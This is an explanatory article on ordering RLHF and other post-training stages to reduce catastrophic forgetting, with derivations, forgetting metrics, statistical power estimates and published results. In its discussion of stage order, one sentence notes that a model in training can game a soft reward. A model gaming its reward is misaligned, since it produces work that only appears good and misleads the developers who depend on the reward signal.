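# Curriculum learning for reinforcement learning from human feedback: ordering tasks to reduce catastrophic forgetting

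## Background: preference training, curricula and forgetting

Curriculum learning for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means planning the order in which a language model trains on tasks, preference objectives or single examples, so that later training does less damage to what the model learned earlier. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. Developers now run RLHF in sequence with several other kinds of training, and every stage changes the same numerical weights. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of ability on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Besides planning the order, developers can reduce forgetting by mixing the tasks together, replaying old material or penalising change in the weights.

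### One model, several rounds of training

A language model starts with pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard next steps, using OpenAI's GPT-3. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contract workers wrote examples of good answers and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The workers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned from such pairs to score answers. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

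*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, added a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a program passes its unit tests.

Imitation is the only sensible first stage, because reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can produce valid attempts, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training. Developers disagree about the order of the later stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference training before verifiable rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) also run RLHF early, then train one domain at a time. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) run it last, after seven other stages, to shorten the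 time during which the model can game a soft reward. They write that this order "does not protect earlier gains", since every later stage updates the same parameters.

Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, so researchers cannot tell from a single sequence which stage caused a given change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five training paths, including both orders of DPO and GRPO (described below).

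### How comparisons and scores become updates

RLHF needs a link between a person's choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adopt. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it amounts to

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

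A person is more likely to prefer an answer the further its reward exceeds the other's. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards does not change the probability.

To fit the reward model $r_\phi$, developers take pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, and minimise

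$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In words: adjust the reward model until the choices people made look probable. The language model $\pi_\theta$ then trains on

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The objective rewards the model being trained for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{ref}$, a frozen copy usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because the model being trained can otherwise collapse onto a single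 high-scoring answer.

This penalty protects somewhat against forgetting, but less than it seems to. It is averaged over the prompts in the current dataset, so an earlier task whose prompts no longer appear gets only indirect protection. The reference model can also change. In the iterative procedure of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the current model becomes the new reference at the start of each iteration, which resets the measured drift to zero even though the distance from the first model may keep growing. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the initial model.

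Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $h(y)$ for the first term on the right, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi$. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

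$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This objective trains the model so that the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is scaled by a factor that depends on how badly the model orders the pair. The factor is one half at the start, when the model equals its reference, and falls below 0.05 once the difference inside the brackets reaches three. A pair that the model has learned therefore contributes almost nothing to further updates.

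Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, works on fresh answers instead of stored pairs. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer gets a score $r_i$, and the method converts scores into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In words: an answer counts as good only if it beats the model's other attempts at the same prompt. If two answers out of eight are correct, with scores of one and zero, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The full objective applies the advantage to every token $t$ of the answer $y_i$:

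$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref}]\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective raises the probability of above-average answers and lowers that of below-average ones, removes the incentive for very large steps, and penalizes drift as before.

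These methods do not specify where the judgements come from. One source is human comparisons, which are noisy. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The meaning of the labels also varies between datasets. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that "chosen" in one popular safety dataset means only the safer of two answers, often still a harmful one, while "rejected" in another tends to mean less helpful. A second source is an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, use one for creative writing and rely on automatic checks for maths, code and general questions. The final stage at Amazon is called RLHF, although a judge model supplies its reward.

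Results obtained with human comparisons, AI judges or automatic checks may not hold for the other kinds of feedback, and one reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. A right-or-wrong check produces ties, and when all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero. A reward model's decimal scores almost never tie exactly, so dividing by their standard deviation can magnify trivial differences on prompts the model has already mastered. A schedule that works around ties therefore has no obvious counterpart when a reward model provides the scores.

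### Tasks, objectives and examples

A curriculum is a planned order of tasks or examples during training. Kumar and colleagues credit the idea to Bengio and colleagues, who showed in 2009 that training on easy examples before hard ones improved convergence compared with a random order. In preference training, a developer can set the order at three levels, the finest of which is single examples.

The coarsest unit a curriculum can order is a whole task or domain. Li and colleagues define a task as a set of prompts together with a reward function. Sequential training finishes one task before starting the next, while joint training draws each batch from the pooled data of all tasks. Four tasks allow 24 orders and eight allow 40,320, so trying every order quickly becomes impractical. Researchers can narrow the choice by measuring backward transfer, which is the change in performance on an earlier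 task after training on a later one.

Preference objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, fall between tasks and examples. These objectives can conflict on the same prompt. When users asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Curricula that order individual examples usually do so by difficulty, which depends on the model as well as the example. A preference pair is easy if the model is already more likely to give the preferred answer before training. The same pair may be hard for another model, or for the same model after it has been trained on something else.

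An order that helps at one of these levels may do nothing at another, because the harm it has to prevent is different. Maths and coding rarely conflict, so a model could in principle be good at both, and a poor order causes avoidable forgetting. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do conflict. If one objective rewards answering a prompt and the other rewards refusing it, training on the second is meant to undo the first on that prompt, and the order determines which objective prevails. Sorting examples within one objective mostly affects how quickly and robustly the model learns it, which is a separate matter from whether the model keeps the skill through the next stage.

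The levels are also hard to separate in practice. Suppose a developer pools chat prompts with competition maths and sorts everything from easy to hard. If nearly all the maths is harder than the chat, the model trains on chat first and maths last. The developer has then trained on two tasks in sequence without choosing their order for its effect on forgetting.

### How one task overwrites another

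Researchers have known about this kind of forgetting since the late 1980s. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces the concern to two papers. McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989 that a network that had learned addition problems involving the number one forgot them after later training, and Ratcliff found similar losses in several other networks.

A model with two weights can show how training on one task causes forgetting of another. Suppose its output for an input $(a, b)$ is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 2 on the input (1, 1). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on task A raises both weights equally until they reach 1 and the model outputs 2. Task B is to output 0 on the input (1, 0), where the model currently outputs 1. Only the first weight affects this output, so training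 on task B lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model now gets task B right, but it outputs 1 on task A instead of 2.

The weights (0, 2) would have satisfied both tasks. Joint training reaches them, but training on B after A does not, because B's updates don't depend on A. Reversing the order damages B instead, since B is already correct at zero weights and training on A then breaks it. In the original order, a second short round of training on A, followed by B again, brings the weights to (0, 1.5) and halves the error on A. Rehearsal, which mixes earlier material into later training, is based on this idea. Some pairs of tasks don't interfere with each other. If task B had used the input (1, −1), training on it would have changed the two weights by equal and opposite amounts, and A's sum would have stayed the same.

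The same pattern appears in language models, which have billions of weights instead of two, although no one can read off which tasks will interfere with each other. *DeepSeekMath* trained a small model on code and then on maths, using ordinary text prediction without rewards. The model's score on one coding benchmark fell by about half, whereas mixing the two kinds of text kept the score up. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, treats joint training as the upper bound for judging any sequential method, and adds that forgetting becomes very likely when the new data come from a different distribution than the old. Even without such a change, skills can decline during training on a single dataset.

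### Stability against coverage

A training schedule has to balance stability and coverage. Stability is how well the model retains earlier abilities through later training. Coverage is the range of tasks, prompts and difficulty levels that still give the model a useful training signal. The two conflict because both draw on the same budget of sampled answers. A clear example is deciding how to handle prompts the model already solves.

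Under GRPO with an automatic check, a prompt provides no learning signal when all $G$ of its sampled answers are right or all are wrong. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers per prompt, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ and about 43% at $p = 0.9$. *DAPO* therefore discards such groups of answers and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. *ReNCE* (2026), another method for training reasoning, permanently removes any prompt that the model solves more than 80% of the time. This saves computation and lets training cover more of the problems the model has yet to learn.

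This reduces stability because a solved prompt, like task A above, provides no training signal while updates from other prompts keep changing the weights it depends on. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on verifiable rewards and found a mix of right and wrong answers in about a fifth of their later checks on prompts the model had once solved every time. When the model slips to, say, twelve correct answers out of sixteen, the group has non-zero advantages again, and training can repair the skill if the prompt is still available to sample.

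Dropping solved prompts is risky mainly when the removal is permanent. While a prompt stays solved, keeping it in the batch uses computation and teaches the model nothing. It becomes useful again only when the model begins to fail on it. A filter that acts on one batch at a time leaves the prompt in the pool, so it can return in a later pass, if there is one. Permanent removal prevents this, and a threshold of 80% removes prompts that can still teach the model something, since a group of eight answers at that success rate contains a mistake about five times in six.

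*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) proposes keeping solved problems in a separate pool and occasionally drawing a small batch from it. The right frequency is hard to choose because small losses are hard to detect. If the model's success rate on a skill falls from 100% to 97%, a group of eight answers will still all be correct 78% of the time. More frequent checks detect the drop sooner, but each check takes the place of a prompt the model has not yet learned.

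## Measuring what later training does to earlier abilities

To choose an order that reduces forgetting, a developer needs to know how much each stage of training weakens earlier abilities. They can measure this by fixing a test set for every ability worth keeping, running all the tests on the starting model, and running them all again after each stage. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets out this kind of protocol for image classifiers trained on labelled pictures.

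Evaluations should test more abilities than the training tasks cover. *CapTrack* (2026), a test suite for forgetting, covers behaviour as well as knowledge. In its legal-domain experiments, instruction tuning lowered a measure of answer completeness by 18.5% for Gemma models and robustness across languages by up to 29.4% for Llama models. A suite of only maths and coding tests would not have detected either loss.

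### The transfer table

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ once training on task $i$ has finished. The row is always the task trained and the column is always the task tested. For a sequence of $T$ tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define average backward transfer as

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big)$$

Average backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from right after its own training stage to the end of all training, taken over every task but the last. If task A falls from 60% to 52% and task B rises from 70% to 71%, average backward transfer is −3.5 points.

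Backward transfer needs to be reported with final accuracy, because a model that learns little has little to forget. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used twenty tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits at a different rotation. When they trained a separate small network on each rotation, backward transfer was necessarily zero, and average accuracy was 56%. A single network trained on all the rotations shuffled together reached 83%.

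To choose an order, a developer needs the separate entries as well as their average. Write $B_{i,j}$ for the change on task $j$ caused by training on task $i$. One way to fill this table is to follow an actual sequence and subtract the scores before each stage from the scores after it. The other is to train a separate copy of the starting model on each task. Li and colleagues did the latter with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an AI judge for creative writing only. Their scores give these changes, in percentage points:

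| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Maths | Coding | General questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +1.4 | +0.3 | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| Coding | −0.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| General questions | −0.4 | +0.9 | +9.8 | −11.2 |
| Creative writing | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.1 |

The diagonal shows ordinary learning, the effect of training on a task on that same task. Each row shows how training on one task affects the others, and each column shows how training on the others affects that task. Training on general questions lowered the creative writing score by 11.2 points, while training on creative writing did not lower the general questions score. Asymmetries like this make the order of training matter. However, because the runs are separate, every entry describes the starting model, and the same training may have a different effect on a model that has already been through two other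 stages.

Li and colleagues use logarithms of accuracy instead of points:

$$B_{i,j} = \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{after training on } i) - \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{start})$$

(Their printed formula omits the index $j$, but their column sums require this reading.) Logs measure proportional change, so they can rank losses differently than percentage points do. If a stage lowers general knowledge from 80% to 70% and coding from 20% to 14%, general knowledge loses more points, 10 versus 6. But coding has the larger log change, −0.36 versus −0.13, because it lost 30% of its score and general knowledge lost only 12.5%.

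Neither scale is the correct one. Logs suit a developer who wants to preserve weak skills, but they exaggerate noise in very low scores and are undefined at zero. They also make losses near the top look trivial. A fall from 98% to 96% is only −0.02 in logs, yet it doubles the number of errors. The developer should choose a scale before seeing the results, because the choice can change which task order looks best.

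### Gains and losses that cancel

Every entry in the table is a difference between two averages, so it can be zero even when the model has changed a lot. If a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly, and after later training gets 20 of those wrong but 20 others right, its accuracy is still 50%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters particularly for knowledge, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

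They therefore compare models question by question. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and their version of backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. Backward transfer minus forgetting is the ordinary change in accuracy. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of questions that go from right to wrong by the number the model originally got right. In the example above, forgetting is 10% on the first definition and 20% on the second. The second is closer to what people mean by forgetting, but it becomes unstable when the starting model got few questions right.

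Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a lucky guess that turns into an unlucky one looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. At accuracy $a$, lucky guesses then make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all answers. They multiply this by the later error rate and subtract the result:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

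Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes the other way. Raw forgetting is 10%, the correction is $(0.2/3)\times 0.3 = 2\%$, and 8% remains. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which its formula does not produce.)

Under the paper's assumptions, the correction is too small for a model whose knowledge has not changed. At 70% accuracy, 10% of all answers are lucky guesses. A second round of guessing should get three quarters of those wrong, so 7.5% of questions would go from right to wrong even though the model had forgotten nothing. The formula removes only 3%, because it applies the error rate for all questions to questions on which the model is guessing. In practice, a model may well repeat its earlier guesses, which would make false changes rarer. It is safer to measure false changes directly, by testing the same model twice and counting the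 answers that change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test in its method.

Harmon and colleagues applied their metric to almost 30 pairs of models, before and after some stage of training, on twelve public benchmarks. The stages ranged from imitation to reinforcement learning, and the scores came from checking the chosen option. Some of the corrected results, as percentages of all questions:

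| Model after training | Questions tested | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B Instruct | Liberal arts | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Instruct | Maths | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Instruct | Culture | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | All | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| OpenMath2 8B (maths only) | All | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B (reasoning) | All | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The first row shows most clearly how gains and losses can cancel. Accuracy on liberal arts hardly moved, although about one answer in nine switched between right and wrong. INTELLECT-2 provides a rough noise floor, since Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training left the model largely unchanged. The losses in the other rows are several times larger than this floor. Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting in widely used models is mostly low to moderate, with exceptions such as models trained on a narrow domain.

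Some of these losses may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers rather than lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring script had trouble finding them. When they tested base models and their coding versions with chat-style prompts instead of worked examples, apparent forgetting grew sharply. Reading a sample of newly wrong answers before reordering the training can help identify a model that has only lost the answer format, which may need a much simpler repair.

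Qin and colleagues apply the same question-by-question approach within a single training run. They score each problem by its success rate over several attempts, so they can also detect partial losses.

### Preference pairs

Preference data usually has no right answer to check, only a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained a model with DPO on two preference objectives in turn and tracked three quantities. All of them start from the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

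$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The reward margin, $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{base}})$, measures how far training has widened the base model's gap in favour of the preferred answer. Relative preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, with ties counting half. The base model scores 50% by definition, even if it already favours most of the preferred answers.

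The length-normalised margin is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and it uses no reference model. Without this averaging, long answers can dominate the mean margin, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. A shift of 0.01 per token changes the total by 3 for a 300-token answer but by only 0.3 for a 30-token answer.

In sequential DPO, each training stage uses the model from the start of that stage as its reference. Evaluation needs a fixed reference, or the scores from different stages won't be comparable. Suppose the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses in some pair is 0 in the base model, 4 after the first stage and 3 after the second, with $\beta = 0.1$. Measured against the base model, the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so three quarters of the gain remains. Measured against the second stage's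 reference, the margin is −0.1, so the pair counts as a failure.

Margin and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Four pairs with margins of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4 have a mean margin of 0.2 and an accuracy of 75%. If later training changes the margins to 3.0, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the mean triples to 0.6 but accuracy drops to 25%, because one pair has improved greatly and the other three are slightly negative. Bhandari and colleagues saw a milder version when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training. The mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230 while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, so reporting only the margin would have hidden the loss in accuracy.

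Sorting pairs by their length-normalised margin after the first stage, then averaging the later change within each quarter, shows where the change falls. However, pairs chosen for their extreme margins tend to move back towards the average whatever the second stage trains. A fall in the top quarter is therefore more convincing evidence of forgetting if it exceeds the fall after a neutral second stage of the same length.

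All of these metrics score stored answers, which removes the randomness of sampling. But the model may never write anything resembling either answer, so the evaluation also needs new answers from the model and a person or an automated judge to assess them.

### How many questions a two-point drop needs

A test set is a sample of possible questions, so a model's score on it has sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because this cancels much of the variation in difficulty. The method works well for measuring forgetting, since the same questions are usually hard for a model before and after a training stage.

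With such a paired comparison, the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, $V$ is simply the share of questions that change in either direction, minus $\delta^2$.

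Suppose a stage makes the model lose 6% of the questions and gain 4%, a net drop of two points. Then $V = 0.10 - 0.0004 = 0.0996$, and

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

More turnover requires more questions. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many benchmarks, $V$ is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. At 70% accuracy that is 0.21, and the number of questions required rises to about 4,100. Detecting a one-point drop takes four times as many.

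Many benchmarks are far smaller than this. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 questions. Wang calculates that two typical models scoring near 50% on it must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, and by 8 points for a paired one. Averaging many answers per question lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. This reduces the error that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions.

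These figures are a reason for caution about the table from Li and colleagues. Its creative-writing column uses two MT-Bench categories with ten questions each. If Wang's rule also applies to a judge's scores, the standard error with one answer per question is about ten points, so the −11.2 could be largely noise. AIME24, one of the six benchmarks in the maths column, has 30 problems. Training on maths lowered the AIME24 score from 18.0% to 14.7%, which is equivalent to one problem.

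Related test questions provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that grouping questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Preference pairs built from the same prompt also need to be grouped. Checking many entries in a table also produces false positives. Eight tasks give 56 off-diagonal entries, and almost three would be expected to look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across all comparisons, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

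### Seeds, checkpoints and judges

Showing that one task order is better than another requires several training runs with each. Random seeds affect the order of the data and the answers the model samples during reinforcement learning, so a model may lose an ability in one run and keep it in another. Testing on more questions measures each run more precisely, but it does not show whether a second run would give the same result. Bhandari and colleagues list a single seed, so their figures describe only those particular runs.

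Scores also vary from one saved checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates this noise with little extra computation, using the spread over the last few checkpoints of a run. Because of this noise, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint can make a model appear to forget when it hasn't. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average. A developer who uses that checkpoint as the "before" model will then see an average drop of about 1.5 points at the next test, even if the next stage does no harm. Using the last checkpoint avoids this, as does selecting on separate questions. Wang instead averaged results over five neighbouring checkpoints in a comparison of two coding runs, which raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

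An AI judge can change between training stages if its provider updates the underlying model or someone edits its instructions. The resulting shift in scores looks the same as a change in the model being tested. Storing every answer and having one frozen version of the judge score all the stages together, in random order, avoids this problem. Human raters' standards also drift, and mixing old answers in with new ones helps detect the drift.

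### Keeping the final test separate

A developer who uses a test set to choose an order cannot use the same test set to show that the order works. If all 24 orders of four tasks were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the best-looking order would appear almost two points better than average. Choosing an order from a transfer table calculated on the test set leaks the same information, though less visibly.

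Li and colleagues calculated the table twice, once from validation questions and once from test questions, and used each version to predict the best order. With the test version, the best predicted order is maths, coding, general questions, then writing, but that order ranks only ninth with the validation version. The best order from the validation version ranks eighth with the test version. Noise is not the only possible cause, because the two sets of questions also differ in content. Either way, a developer who chose the top order from the test table would have been fitting the order to those particular questions.

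It is safest to split the questions into two parts before training begins. The first part is used to build the transfer table and choose the task order and checkpoints. The second is not used until those choices are final. Questions that share a passage, prompt or source should go into the same part, since near-copies on both sides of the split would leak information between the parts.

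## How much is forgotten when no order is planned

Planning an order takes extra measurements and training runs, so it is worthwhile only if it gives better results than training without one. In experiments with no planned order, drops in scores on earlier abilities range from nothing measurable to more than 30 points. Much of this variation comes from who wrote the training answers and how large the model updates are.

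### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, their version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons, scored worse than the original on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to do what people want.

Their remedy was to keep training on some ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the objective:

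$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The term rewards the model for still predicting such text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the drops in performance on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while labelers liked the answers about as much as before. Reading and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. Raising the KL penalty instead lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

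Since GPT-3 is the baseline, the tax may include damage from the supervised stage. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the preference stage alone. They started with a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that had already learned to follow instructions. In each round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the ones that a reward model scored highest. The preference data were human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then got worse, so an early check would have missed that decline.

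Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, penalties on weight change, low-rank updates and distillation. All four reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training, $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$, generally gave the best trade-off, and it also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

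Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Retaining by Doing*, whether supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning on the same task. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering multiple-choice general knowledge questions, or solving Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. An automatic check scored every answer. For supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, competition maths and two safety tests.

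For the two larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model and training task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
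| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Some of the drop in scores after supervised training probably reflects a change in answering style rather than lost knowledge. Llama's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after supervised training on Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that now answers everything as if it were a number puzzle would get that score without having forgotten much.

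GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in three ways: it trains on on-policy data (answers sampled from the current model), it usually includes a KL penalty, and it weights answers by their advantages. Chen and colleagues tested whether the penalty or the advantages explained the difference in forgetting. Dropping the penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. With REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's advantage calculation, models mostly learned less. They forgot as little as with GRPO when trained on knowledge or Countdown, but more when trained on instruction following, where the larger Llama lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. The penalty and the advantages may therefore offer some protection on that task.

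In the more convincing test, the researchers made supervised training more on-policy. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had written still caused severe forgetting. When they instead sampled new answers from the current model before each pass through the data, two Qwen models forgot little or nothing and still learned the task. To limit forgetting, the answers apparently have to come from a recent version of the model.

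Lin and colleagues used a similar procedure and found pronounced forgetting, so on-policy sampling evidently does not guarantee retention by itself. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and lengths of training, so it is hard to say why their results differ. One difference that matters for RLHF is that Chen and colleagues filtered answers with a right-or-wrong check, while Lin and colleagues ranked them with a learned reward model.

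### Why a model's own answers might protect old skills

Chen and colleagues build intuition by treating every possible answer as a point on a line. The ideal distribution has an old peak at −3, which represents existing knowledge and holds three quarters of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, which represents the task to be learned. The model starts with peaks at −3.5, close to the old peak, and at 0.5, well short of the new one.

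In supervised fine-tuning, every example comes from the new peak. The loss is large when the model gives an example little probability, so training stretches the model's second peak towards 3.5 to cover the examples, which takes probability away from the old peak. When the model's overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak has dropped by 0.12.

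In reinforcement learning, the model trains on samples from its own two peaks. Samples from the second peak score higher the closer they are to 3.5, so training moves this peak toward 3.5. Samples from the old peak already fit the ideal distribution, so they change the model little and the old peak stays largely intact.

The advantage disappears if the model starts with only one peak. It then has to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning loses slightly more overlap than supervised training, 0.70 against 0.64. Reinforcement learning also begins to forget when the second peak starts further from its target. In practice, the advantage requires a model that can already produce something like a good answer. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) describes the same limit for training with verifiable rewards, which causes little forgetting but cannot teach a skill the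 model lacks. The peaks are only an analogy, since a real model gives a separate distribution of answers for each prompt.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning forgot less, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science and tool use. Their rewards were right-or-wrong checks, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They then looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under any method, and settled on

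$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

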